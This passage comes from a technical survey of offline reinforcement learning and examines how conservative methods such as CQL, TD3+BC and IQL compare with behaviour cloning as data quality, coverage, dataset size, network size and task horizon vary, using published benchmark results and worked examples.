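The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. On HalfCheetah's high-quality data with 999 episodes, CQL earned 9,346 and the recorded return averages 7,836, an apparent gain of 1,510. But the policy that produced the data would have earned 9,020 without the added noise, and cloning earned 9,136 because it averages out much of that noise, so CQL beat the clone by only 210. Qin and colleagues recommend comparing offline RL with the noise-free policy, since a company would normally already be running it.

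An algorithm can beat cloning by only a small margin even when the data supports a larger improvement. On HalfCheetah's medium data with 999 episodes, cloning achieved a return of 6,077, CQL 6,580 and MOPO 7,958, so the data supported a return at least 1,378 higher than CQL's. But MOPO and CQL differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to CQL's penalty, and MOPO achieved only 2,857 on the high-quality data.

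*Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) uses NeoRL's mid-sized walking-robot datasets, with about 1,000 episodes each, to test learning from narrow, limited data. A successor, NeoRL-2, adds delays and outside disturbances to tasks from industry, nuclear fusion and healthcare. In *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026), TD3+BC had the highest total score of seven existing methods on NeoRL-2, ahead of cloning and CQL. The paper's new method, which adapts its constraint to the data, had a substantially higher total and the best result on four of the seven datasets. TD3+BC's fixed imitation term thus did better than pure imitation overall but still gave up some available return.

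### Levels and instructions outside the data

Cloning also did well when the test environments differed from those in the data. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) collected data from a limited number of levels in Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, and a limited number of instructions for WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They then tested the agents on new levels and instructions, where offline methods did worse than online RL. A workshop version, *A Study of Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reports that cloning typically outperformed both offline RL and sequence models, which predict actions from earlier parts of an episode.

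Conservatism may contribute to this result, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Penalties mark which actions are unfamiliar in the training levels, and a network has to extrapolate both penalties and rewards to new levels. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to uneven coverage, which can lead a network to learn a misleading pattern of low values. Offline methods also did worse than online RL on the training levels, so some of the gap isn't caused by the new levels.

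Researchers were still developing methods to address the problem in 2025. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses CoinRun, Maze and three other Procgen games, partly because earlier offline methods had performed poorly on them. It compares its method with behavior cloning, CQL, IQL and BCQ on unseen levels.

### When poor recordings outnumber good ones

When a dataset contains a few good actions and many bad ones, a conservative method may stay close to the bad ones. Suppose a task has a single decision. An expert's action, worth 1, makes up 5% of the data, and a novice's action, worth 0, makes up the rest. Under the KL constraint above, the policy's probability for each action is proportional to $\pi_\beta(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/w}$. At $w=1$, the policy takes the expert's action only 12.5% of the time, even with exact Q-values.

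*Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by changing how often training uses each trajectory (a recorded episode). The method rescales the returns to run from 0 to 1 and gives trajectory $i$, with rescaled return $G_i$, a weight proportional to $e^{G_i/T}$. A lower $T$ favours high returns more strongly. At $T=0.25$, the expert's share in the example rises from 5% to 74%, and the policy takes the expert's action 89% of the time. The penalty is as strong as before but now pulls the policy towards better behaviour.

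"Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting" tests CQL, IQL and TD3+BC on 62 D4RL datasets, with and without a weighting that samples high-return trajectories more often. Weighting significantly improved all three algorithms on mixed datasets where few trajectories earned rewards, and did at least as well as ordinary sampling on more uniform datasets. Each comparison kept the learning algorithm the same, so the results are good evidence that low-return trajectories had been limiting the policies' performance.

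Hong and colleagues measure the room for improvement by averaging the squared excess of each return over the mean, with returns below the mean contributing zero. If a fraction $p$ of trajectories earn 1 and the others earn 0, this measure is $p(1-p)^2$. It is zero when all or none of the trajectories succeed and largest when a third do.

Weighting trajectories by return can favor lucky outcomes over good actions. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The highest-return trajectories all come from the second action, so a very low $T$ trains the policy to choose it, even though its average reward is only 0.1. The theoretical guarantee therefore assumes a deterministic environment, although Hong and colleagues also found improvements in some stochastic ones.

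Another experiment also shows that TD3+BC depends on the policy it imitates. In *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained clones on the top, middle and bottom 5% of trajectories in four D4RL datasets, then trained TD3 to stay close to each clone. The policies tied to the best clones did far better than those tied to the worst, but every policy matched or beat its own clone. The constraint thus limited how much the policies could improve, but it did not reduce them to pure imitation.

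Datasets can also cover states unevenly. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied data in which a few states are common and many are rare. They found CQL ineffective on such data and improved it by retrieving related past experiences. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2023) argues that the usual constraints pull the policy towards bad actions wherever those are common, because the constraints apply equally to every recorded action.

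A simpler approach is to clone only the best trajectories, without a critic. On mixed data this removes many bad actions, but it also discards most of the information about rare states. In Kumar and colleagues' bound, keeping a tenth of the data makes the term for missing states ten times as large, which raises it from 0.05 to 0.5 with the earlier numbers. This increase can outweigh the benefit of better examples.

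Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the trajectories but give more weight to those with higher returns. Their policies imitate actions and take a target return as an input. They also add a regulariser that discourages unfamiliar actions when the target is very high. Together, the weighting and the regulariser improved one return-conditioned method by 18% on D4RL's walking and running tasks, and Decision Transformer, a sequence model, by 8%.

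Cloning whole trajectories also can't make full use of good segments in bad episodes. In one episode, the agent may reach the middle of a maze efficiently and then get lost, while in another it wanders at first but finishes well. Selecting by total return might discard both. Q-learning can combine the two good halves because it assigns a value to each state and action, unless the penalty is strong enough to prevent it.

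### Tuning, value errors and policy extraction

Poor tuning may explain many of offline RL's losses to cloning, and Kumar and colleagues' results support this explanation, but users need a way to tune without trial runs. Qin and colleagues tried to choose among trained Walker2d policies with fitted Q evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from recorded data alone. On a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, its top choices averaged 0.09, while a random choice would have averaged 0.43. Watching for a peak in the Q-values worked much better on Kumar and colleagues' arm tasks, so how well offline tuning works depends heavily on the method.

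Another possible cause is policy extraction, the step that turns estimated values into a policy. In IQL, this step is weighted imitation. Suppose two actions are equally common in the data, and IQL has correctly estimated their Q-values as 10 and 8. Its policy takes the better action 55% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and 99.8% of the time at $\beta=3$. The loss at $\beta=0.1$ comes from extraction, but it is also a loss from conservatism, because a small $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the data.

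Value errors are easier to separate from conservatism because they can make a policy perform worse than the clone. On Mandlekar and colleagues' paired attempts, CQL had a success rate of 6%, compared with the clone's 64%. Sweeping the penalty weight $\alpha$ on the same data would help to show why. If a larger $\alpha$ raised CQL's success rate towards the clone's, the original penalty was too weak to control the value errors. If a smaller $\alpha$ raised it, the penalty itself was probably distorting the values.

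## Results from random data to expert data

How well a policy that copies the data performs depends on how good the recordings are, so the same degree of caution should lower performance more on some datasets than on others. Ni and colleagues published scores for 16 methods on D4RL's walking and running robots, covering every tier except expert data. The table averages these scores across HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d within each tier, with differences computed before rounding. VIPO, a conservative method from 2025 that plans with a learned model, has the highest overall average of the 16.

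| Data | CQL | VIPO | Best score on each dataset | Best minus CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.0 | 32.0 | 37.6 | 23.6 |
| Medium-replay | 69.5 | 95.1 | 95.8 | 26.4 |
| Medium | 62.8 | 93.6 | 100.5 | 37.7 |
| Medium-expert | 100.3 | 113.6 | 115.9 | 15.5 |

Seven of the twelve best scores come from methods that, like CQL, are conservative, and the other five come from NEUBAY, which has no uncertainty penalty. The last column therefore doesn't measure how much performance CQL loses by being conservative. Hopper medium contributes most to the gap of 37.7. CQL scored 61.9 there and NEUBAY 54.2, while seven other conservative methods scored above 100, so conservatism in general doesn't explain CQL's low score on that dataset.

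Picking the highest of many scores also favors lucky results. If 15 methods were all as good as CQL and each average had a standard error of 5 points, the highest of the 15 averages would be about 9 points above the true value. NEUBAY's winning score on Walker2d medium, 106.4, has a standard error of about 9. Comparing CQL only with VIPO reduces the average gap from 25.8 points to 22.0, so selection probably explains only a modest part of the gap. Oracle tuning for each dataset adds to the upward bias.

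Ni and colleagues' penalty sweep on NEUBAY gives a cleaner comparison. These are its tier averages.

| Data | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ | Lost at $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.9 | 24.7 | 6.7 | 25.2 |
| Medium-replay | 94.0 | 81.8 | 51.2 | 42.8 |
| Medium | 79.7 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 12.6 |
| Medium-expert | 114.9 | 110.0 | 104.6 | 10.3 |

The heaviest penalty removes 79% of the score on random data and 9% on medium-expert data. The largest loss in points is on medium-replay data, where there was much more return to lose. On medium data, where the gap between methods was widest, the score falls by only 12.6 points. The sweep's bias towards $\lambda=0$ may inflate these losses, but the pattern across tiers is better evidence about conservatism than the gaps between CQL and the other methods.

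### Why expert data can hide the cost

Lu and colleagues included expert data in their 2022 experiments on learning from camera images. The table shows the scores for a simulated walking robot. The highest possible score is 100, and "TD3+BC term" means the image-based algorithm DrQ-v2 with TD3+BC's imitation term added.

| Data | Average in the data | Cloning | TD3+BC term | CQL | Offline DV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
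| Random | 4.2 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 14.4 | 28.7 |
| Medium-replay | 14.5 | 16.5 | 28.7 | 11.4 | 56.5 |
| Medium | 44.0 | 40.9 | 46.8 | 14.8 | 34.1 |
| Medium-expert | 70.4 | 47.7 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 43.9 |
| Expert | 97.0 | 91.5 | 68.4 | 89.6 | 4.8 |

The expert recordings average 97.0, so a perfect copy of that policy would be at most 3 points short of the optimum. A method could therefore score very well while ignoring the rewards. CQL's 89.6 is close to the clone's 91.5, and we can't tell from these two scores whether CQL learned anything from the rewards. CQL scores 7.4 points below the data, which must be mostly because it failed to reproduce the expert, since full imitation would have left it at most 3 points below the optimum.

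On random data, a policy that copied the data perfectly would score about 4. The method with the TD3+BC term scored 5.5, while Offline DV2 scored 28.7 on the same data, so the data allowed a score at least 23 points higher. The constraint may not account for all of that difference, because Offline DV2 is model-based and has its own penalty.

Random data can also contain too little to learn from, and then even a very cautious method loses almost nothing compared with its rivals. CQL scored 31.3 on D4RL's random HalfCheetah data but about 5 on Hopper and Walker2d, where the best of all 16 methods reached only 33.4 and 34.1. HalfCheetah episodes always run to full length, but a randomly controlled Hopper or Walker2d soon falls over, which ends the episode, so the data contain very little walking.

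Longer episodes don't guarantee useful data, though. Lu and colleagues consider their random recordings harder to learn from than D4RL's because the episodes continue after a fall, which fills the dataset with failed states. The usefulness of the recordings seems to depend on whether they include states that a good policy would visit.

### Separating quality from coverage

Data quality can't fully explain the order of the scores. CQL did better overall on medium-replay data than on medium data, although the medium datasets are several times larger and contain none of the agent's early failures. Hopper accounts for all of this advantage, with CQL scoring 86.3 on its medium-replay data and 61.9 on its medium data. On the other two robots, CQL scored higher on the medium data, but by less than 3 points. The small, varied datasets were therefore about as useful as the large, uniform ones, even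 though most of their episodes were worse.

To study the two properties separately, Schweighofer, Dinu and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, defined trajectory quality (TQ) and state-action coverage (SACo):

$$\mathrm{TQ}=\frac{\bar g(\mathcal D)-\bar g(\mathcal D_{\text{random}})}{\bar g(\mathcal D_{\text{expert}})-\bar g(\mathcal D_{\text{random}})},\qquad \mathrm{SACo}=\frac{u(\mathcal D)}{u(\mathcal D_{\text{replay}})}$$

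Here $\bar g$ is the average return of a dataset's trajectories, and $u$ is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset. The replay dataset contains everything an online agent recorded during training, and has as many steps as the dataset being measured. A dataset with 8,000 distinct pairs has a SACo of 0.4 if the replay dataset has 20,000.

They built 150 datasets from six small, deterministic environments with discrete actions. Each dataset came from a random policy, an expert, an expert that acted at random 20% of the time, a mixture of 80% random and 20% expert data, or an agent's full training history. They trained each of nine algorithms five times on every dataset, which produced 6,750 policies.

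- Behaviour cloning needed high TQ. Its coverage mattered little, as one would expect of imitation.
- DQN and two of its variants, which have no constraint, needed high SACo.
- CQL, BCQ and critic-regularised regression (imitation weighted by a critic) did well if either measure was high, or if both were moderate.
- Two methods that estimate the behaviour policy's values, then act greedily on them, tended to need high SACo but varied a lot between environments.

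The constrained methods' advantage over the DQN family was largest when the data had high quality and low coverage. Schweighofer and colleagues scored each run by its best checkpoint in the real environment, so a method that peaked early and then collapsed would still be judged by its peak.

*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) reports a similar difference between DQN and CQL. DQN was unreliable even on high-quality data if coverage was poor, and it improved substantially when the researchers enforced coverage. CQL gained little because its pessimism had already compensated for the missing actions, at least on data that included good trajectories.

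A dataset can cover actions well but states poorly, or the reverse. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that a random policy tries many actions but only in the states it can reach. A fixed heuristic may reach much better states but record only one action in each, which makes the heuristic very hard to outperform. SACo combines both kinds of coverage in one count, and it gives a useless state-action pair the same weight as one on the best policy's path. The coverage ratio $C_\pi$ in the theory instead depends on where the policy goes.

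More recently, *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) also found that results generally improved with wider state coverage, even when the recorded actions got worse. Its explanation is that a trained policy often fails in states it first meets at test time, and wider data includes more of those states. It recommends collecting broad data, particularly around the states a good policy would visit.

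*Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024) studied games in which each agent in a very large population responds to the population's overall behaviour. Data coverage predicted performance well, but trajectory quality predicted it only weakly, except when the data was fully random or expert.

### Joining good parts of different episodes

Varied data is useful partly because it permits stitching, the joining of good parts of different trajectories, as in the earlier maze example. Suppose every episode in a dataset passes through the same state, M, and has a return of 5. Some episodes earn all of it before M, and the rest earn all of it afterwards.

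Without discounting, Q-learning assigns a value of 5 to the action that the second kind of episode takes at M. The next backups carry that value to the start of the first kind of episode, where the total becomes $5+5=10$. A policy that starts like the first kind and finishes like the second earns 10, twice as much as any episode in the data.

A penalty can prevent this even when the values are exact. The table shows the expected return from the first kind's starting point when the KL constraint from the previous section, with penalty strength $w$, applies to the choice at M.

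| Share of the better action at M | Cloning | $w=5$ | $w=1$ | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.50 | 8.66 | 9.97 | 10 |
| 1% | 5.05 | 5.13 | 8.00 | 10 |

With equal shares, $w=1$ barely lowers performance. When the good continuation is rare, the same penalty lowers performance by 2 points, and $w=5$ removes nearly all the benefit of stitching. Offline RL can therefore improve a lot on imitation when the data is mixed, but a badly chosen penalty can remove much of that gain.

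A high score on mixed data doesn't prove that a policy is stitching, however. On medium-expert data, a policy can do well by following the expert's half and ignoring the rest. Medium-replay data has no expert half to follow, because the recording stopped when the agent was only half trained. The best scores there still average 95.8, close to the reference expert's 100. Stitching may account for much of the improvement over the half-trained agent, but many of the leading methods also train in learned simulators, where they can discover actions missing from the data.

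### When random data beat better data

The clearest recent case for coverage comes from factory scheduling. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained policies for the flexible job shop problem. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations, each operation can run on one or more machines, and the aim is to finish the last operation as early as possible. Their algorithm, CDQAC, is an actor-critic method with CQL's penalty on its value estimates.

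Data for 500 problems of each training size came from four sources: simple dispatching rules, a genetic algorithm that evolves good schedules, both of these together, and random choices among the available assignments. The last four columns below give the percentage gap between a schedule's length and that of the best known or solver-generated schedule, so lower is better. Coverage is relative to the rule-based data.

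| Data | Schedules per problem | Coverage | Quality | Best in the data | Cloning | IQL | CDQAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 16 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 14.1 | 29.1 | 19.9 | 12.3 |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 3.0 | 0.89 | 6.7 | 13.9 | 20.7 | 13.1 |
| Both | 216 | 4.0 | 0.81 | 6.7 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| Random | 100 | 7.7 | 0.58 | 28.2 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 10.7 |

CDQAC did best when trained on random schedules and worst when trained on the genetic algorithm's much better ones. Its lead over cloning was 11.2 points on the random data but less than 1 point on the genetic data, so the high-quality data again produced a policy hardly better than imitation. That policy also fell far short of the best available result, the genetic algorithm's own schedules, which had a gap of only 6.7%. CDQAC beat 6.7% only when it sampled 100 schedules and kept the best, and then the random data (5.86%) and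 the combined data (5.87%) gave nearly the same gap.

Van Remmerden and colleagues explain the result through pessimism and stitching. Random schedules include the outcomes of many alternative choices, which helps the critic distinguish bad actions from unfamiliar ones. They also contain many parts that can be stitched together. A random scheduler that makes 50 decisions with ten options each has a $10^{-50}$ chance of producing a particular schedule, but a one in ten chance of making a particular choice in a state it has reached.

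IQL did worst on the random data. This fits this account, because IQL's backups never use unrecorded actions and so don't need evidence about them.

Coverage correlated strongly with CDQAC's gap across eight datasets (rank correlation −0.95), while quality did not (0.16). Some of that correlation may reflect dataset size. Unlike Schweighofer and colleagues, the scheduling team didn't compare datasets of equal size, and the random data holds about six times as many schedules as the rule-based data. But size can't explain the poor results from the genetic algorithm's dataset, which is twice as large as the random one.

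A further experiment makes the coverage explanation more convincing. The researchers kept all 200 genetic schedules per problem and added 50 from dispatching rules that made a random choice 20% of the time. CDQAC's gap fell from 13.1% to 10.5%, slightly below its gap on purely random data, though that difference was not statistically significant. The genetic data had evidently lacked alternatives, which a modest number of varied schedules supplied.

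Two features of scheduling make random data unusually informative. Every schedule contains the same number of decisions, so even a very bad one runs to completion. Each decision's reward is the negative of the time it adds to the partial schedule, so the rewards add up exactly to the objective. The researchers removed each feature in turn, training only on the smallest problems.

| Data | Standard | Episodes end early | Every negative reward becomes −1 | Reward only at the end |
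|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 11.9 | 27.4 | 19.8 | 13.7 |
| Genetic algorithm | 11.9 | 38.0 | 17.6 | 12.9 |
| Both | 11.9 | 33.8 | 17.7 | 12.9 |
| Random | 11.6 | 39.1 | 20.5 | 13.7 |

Random data went from best to worst or joint worst in all three tests. When each step had a 10% chance of ending the episode, only about one 50-step schedule in 200 would have reached the end, so the data contained very few of the later decisions. The reward changes made it harder to recognise good parts of bad schedules. The reversal is modest, because random data began only 0.3 points ahead on these small problems, and several of the later differences are within the variation between runs. But it fits the robot results, where random episodes often end in a fall before anything useful happens.

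The same team also removed CQL's penalty while training on random schedules. The gap grew by only a relative 2.5% on average, for example from 11.2% to 11.5% on the smallest problems. With coverage this broad, a mild penalty ($\alpha=0.05$) slightly improved the result. The team did not repeat the test on the genetic algorithm's narrower data, where the penalty had far more untried actions to suppress.

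## Experiments with more data and larger models

In the scheduling experiments, a mild penalty did no harm when the data was broad. But a dataset can grow a thousandfold and still contain the same few behaviours, so conservatism may still reduce performance on larger datasets. Researchers who scale up offline RL may add samples, add variety or enlarge the network, and these changes should affect this loss differently.

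### More samples, broader data and larger networks

Suppose a task has a single decision. Action A gives an average reward of 0.5 and action B gives 0.7, but the behaviour policy picks B only 1% of the time. The table shows the expected reward under two cautious rules, assuming every sample average equals the true mean. The count-based rule uses the $1/\sqrt n$ penalty from the earlier bandits, and the other rule uses the KL constraint with strength $w=0.1$.

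| Dataset | Count-based penalty | KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 recordings, 1% of them B | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 recordings, 1% of them B | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 recordings, 50% of them B | 0.70 | 0.68 |

With 1,000 recordings, B has ten samples and a penalty of 0.32, so the count-based rule picks A. With ten times as many recordings, the penalty falls to 0.1 and the rule picks B. The KL constraint's result stays the same because it depends on B's share of the data. Making B half of the data helps under both rules. CQL and TD3+BC also give conservatism a fixed weight, so extra samples from the same policy should do little to reduce the performance they lose.

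A larger network would make no difference here because two numbers describe the problem exactly. On a real task, a larger network can represent values and policies more accurately, but it can also fit the penalty more accurately, so there is no obvious reason for the penalty to reduce performance any less.

### Exploratory data

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest test of breadth in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*. They ran nine data-collection algorithms on simulated robots without any task reward. One acted at random, three looked for transitions that a predictive model got wrong, two tried to cover as many states as possible, and three learned distinct skills. Each normally recorded a million transitions.

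The researchers then relabelled each transition with the reward that a chosen task would have given. They could therefore use a single dataset from a walking robot to train policies for standing, walking and running. They call this procedure ExORL.

Each relabelled dataset was used to train behaviour cloning, three conservative methods (TD3+BC, CQL and critic-regularised regression) and plain TD3, which has no safeguard for offline training. Plain TD3 usually did best. TD3+BC adds an imitation penalty to TD3, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of that penalty.

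TD3+BC did better when the data came from an agent learning the task the policy was later tested on. The imitation term therefore helped on this task-directed data and hurt on exploratory data, although the datasets were the same size.

The imitation term can hurt performance even when the data covers the best action. Suppose the recorded actions are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the critic correctly values action $a$ at $50+5a$, so the best action is 1. The imitation term pulls the policy towards the average recorded action, which is 0. At the default $\alpha=2.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the objective peaks at $a=0.125$, only an eighth of the way to the best action. A larger dataset with the same spread wouldn't change this. The policy would need an $\alpha$ of 20 to reach the best action.

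Yarats and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of data, keeping the total at a million transitions. On the task that the task-directed data was collected for, a fairly small share of exploratory data let TD3 match TD3+BC trained on task-directed data alone. On other tasks, TD3 did nearly as well with 25% exploratory data as with 100%. TD3+BC did not benefit from the mixed datasets in the same way.

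On a reaching task with a robot arm, random actions produced better data than any of the exploration algorithms, which moved the arm into low-reward positions outside its workspace.

To test the effect of dataset size, the team collected between 100,000 and 10 million transitions on the walking robot. All five learning methods improved with more data, but TD3 remained the best at every size, and TD3+BC still trailed it with 100 times as much data. Most of the collection algorithms kept exploring, so the larger datasets were probably more varied too. But the random collector's policy never changes, and TD3 still improved with more of its data.

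The team tuned the penalty strengths on task-directed data from a running cheetah and then used them throughout. For TD3+BC, they chose $\alpha = 2.5$ from values between 0.01 and 50. On exploratory data, a value of 50 might have brought it much closer to TD3 and reduced the gap between them. The gap therefore measures the performance lost by using a setting chosen on narrower data. For CQL, they chose 0.01, the lowest of seven values, so its penalty was probably light and other features of the algorithm may explain part of its gap.

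### From a million transitions to a billion

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. It used four simulated tasks. In the first, a robot arm had to move eight cubes to given positions. In the next two, the arm had to solve puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, based on the game Lights Out, where pressing a button also changes its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid robot had to walk through a giant maze.

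The policy received the goal as an input, and the reward showed only whether the robot had reached it. Scripted controllers generated the data by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places. To make learning easier, the researchers supplied exact positions instead of camera images and avoided goals that might require generalising beyond the data.

They tested four standard methods:

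- Flow behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions with a generative model.
- IQL works as described earlier, except that its policy follows the critic's gradient and has an imitation term.
- Contrastive RL (CRL) learns which future states tend to follow each action, without using backups.
- SAC+BC adds an imitation term to SAC, much as TD3+BC does to TD3.

None of the methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions. On the eight-cube task, every method scored zero at every data size. The table shows average success rates on the puzzles, in percent.

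| Puzzle and method | 1M | 10M | 100M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 buttons, cloning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 buttons, IQL | 8 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 20 buttons, CRL | 0 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| 20 buttons, SAC+BC | 17 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| 24 buttons, cloning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 buttons, IQL | 0 | 18 | 13 | 12 |
| 24 buttons, CRL | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 24 buttons, SAC+BC | 9 | 14 | 14 | 16 |

Many of the scores on the 20-button puzzle are close to 20% because the test has five goals and the methods could reach only one of them. With a billion transitions, IQL succeeded on that goal 97% of the time and never on the other four. More data made IQL and CRL more reliable on the easiest goal without helping them reach the harder ones.

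The methods learned something from the rewards, since cloning almost never succeeded. Poor data is unlikely to explain the failures, because the same methods generally improved with more data on easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, which were recorded using the same kind of controller.

Even with the same controller, increasing the number of samples also increased the coverage of states. Twenty buttons have $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible patterns of lights. Park and colleagues estimate that a billion transitions contain about 10 million separate behaviours, such as button presses. By that estimate, a million transitions would contain about 10,000, enough to visit at most 1% of the patterns.

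An earlier study led by Park, *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, separated value learning, policy extraction and generalisation to states met at test time. Park and colleagues summarise it as showing that poor policy extraction and poor generalisation can both limit the benefits of more data. It also found that a policy that follows the critic's gradient scales better than one trained by weighted imitation, IQL's original method.

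If a better action lies just outside the recorded range, more samples from that range won't help weighted imitation find it, while a policy that follows the gradient can move towards it. The 2025 experiments used the gradient method for IQL and up to 100 times as much data as the earlier study, but the standard methods still stopped improving well short of 100%.

### Larger networks

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues trained conservative Q-learning on 40 Atari games, with networks of up to 80 million parameters. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists their method, Scaled QL, among those that scale up data, network size and auxiliary training, which adds learning tasks to improve the network's internal representations. Park and colleagues distinguish this kind of work, where one agent learns more tasks, from their own tests of harder tasks.

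A larger network can improve results without reducing the performance lost to conservatism. Suppose it recognises objects on the screen more accurately, and scores rise by 20 points both with and without a conservatism penalty. The penalty then lowers the score by as much as it did with the smaller network.

Larger networks helped much less on the harder robot tasks. Park and colleagues trained SAC+BC on the billion-transition datasets with networks up to 35 times as large, reaching 591 million parameters. This improved some results, but performance often levelled off and sometimes fell as the networks grew, and the eight-cube task remained unsolved. The largest networks took eight days to train, so the team couldn't rule out that even larger ones would do better.

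None of eight other kinds of changes solved the problem on all four tasks either. They included Transformers (the architecture behind most language models), ten Q-networks instead of two, larger batches and five times as much training. Weight decay, a regularisation method that keeps a network's weights small, helped in the maze but not on the other tasks.

Weight decay isn't conservatism in the sense used here, because it doesn't specifically discourage actions missing from the data. None of the nine tests varied the strength of SAC+BC's imitation term, so they provide no evidence about whether a weaker constraint would have helped.

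### Why long tasks are harder

Park and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the horizon (the number of steps over which the agent has to plan), because backups pass on errors that can accumulate over thousands of steps.

They tested this explanation on the combination lock, a simple problem with a row of $H$ states. Each state has one correct action, which moves the agent forward one state, and one wrong action, which sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of $-1$ for every step until it reaches the end.

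Accurate values matter most at the start. With 4,096 states, the correct first action has a value of roughly −4,100. The wrong first action leaves the agent where it was and wastes one step, so its value is only 1 lower. Near the end, a wrong action wastes thousands of steps and is much easier to recognise. Errors grow with distance from the end, so they are largest at the start, where the difference between the two actions is smallest.

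The researchers compared ordinary DQN with a version that used 64-step backups, which reduces the number of successive backups in a 4,096-step task from about 4,096 to 64. As the task length $H$ increased from 256 to 4,096, ordinary DQN's performance fell faster than the 64-step version's. Its value estimates were also much further from the true values, although both versions fit their own backup targets about equally well. Larger networks and lower learning rates gave little or no improvement.

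Neither version had a conservative penalty, and the data covered every state and action evenly. Long-horizon failures can therefore occur without conservatism, so the penalty may not cause all of the gap between a conservative method and the optimum on long tasks.

The maze results also fit this explanation. After a million training steps on a billion transitions, CRL, which doesn't use backups, averaged 62%, while SAC+BC averaged 5%. However, CRL's scores varied widely between runs.

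### What shorter horizons changed

Park and colleagues then gave SAC+BC longer backups, covering 25 steps on the puzzles and 50 on the other tasks. They also introduced SHARSA, which divides decisions between an upper and a lower level. The upper level proposes 32 subgoals by imitating the data and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. The lower level imitates the actions that led to such subgoals in the data. The table shows the success rates.

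| Task and method | 1M | 10M | 100M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 buttons, SAC+BC with longer backups | 0 | 40 | 71 | 71 |
| 20 buttons, SHARSA | 0 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| 24 buttons, SAC+BC with longer backups | 0 | 16 | 21 | 36 |
| 24 buttons, SHARSA | 0 | 57 | 64 | 71 |
| Eight cubes, SAC+BC with longer backups | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight cubes, SHARSA | 0 | 16 | 36 | 21 |

With a dataset of a billion transitions, longer backups raised SAC+BC's score on the 20-button puzzle from 16% to 71%, but with only a million transitions, they lowered it from 17% to 0%.

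The two versions of SAC+BC also used different imitation weights, because the researchers tuned each method separately. With longer backups, the weight fell from 0.3 to 0.1 on the puzzles and from 0.1 to 0.03 in the maze. Part of the improvement may therefore come from weaker imitation. More accurate values could explain why weaker imitation worked, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Longer backups also make the value estimates depend more on the recorded behaviour. If a recorded robot took 25 steps to press a button it could have pressed in 15, a 25-step backup includes the ten wasted steps, while one-step backups could combine better actions from other recordings. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes near-optimal behaviour within short segments of the data.

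SHARSA relies heavily on imitation, which keeps it close to recorded behaviour, yet it scored 96% on a puzzle where SAC+BC scored 16%. It avoids copying whole episodes because it can choose a different subgoal at each stage, but it can miss a rare subgoal. If the cloned policy proposes the best subgoal 5% of the time, 32 proposals have an 81% chance of including it, but at 1% the chance falls to 28%.

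On the eight-cube task with a billion transitions, a two-level policy that used only imitation scored 27%, while SHARSA, which chooses subgoals by value, scored 21%. Choosing subgoals by value did help with 100 million transitions, where SHARSA scored 36% and the imitation policy scored 26%. No method solved all four tasks completely.

### Penalty strength at each data size

With more data, an agent's score can rise even as it loses more performance to conservatism. Suppose a fixed penalty gives a score of 40 with a million transitions and 60 with 100 million, while the best penalty at each size would give 45 and 80. The fixed penalty's score rises by 20 points, but its shortfall from the best penalty grows from 5 points to 20.

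Both large comparisons have this problem. Yarats and colleagues used the same penalty settings for every data size. Park and colleagues tuned the imitation weight for each task on a billion transitions and didn't retune it for the smaller datasets.

If larger datasets need a weaker penalty, one tuned on the largest dataset will be too weak for the smallest. That would lower the scores at a million transitions and exaggerate the benefit of adding data. It might explain why SAC+BC with longer backups scored zero on both puzzles at that size, though longer backups may also need more data. Tuning on a small dataset would make the penalty too strong for larger ones and hide some of their benefit.

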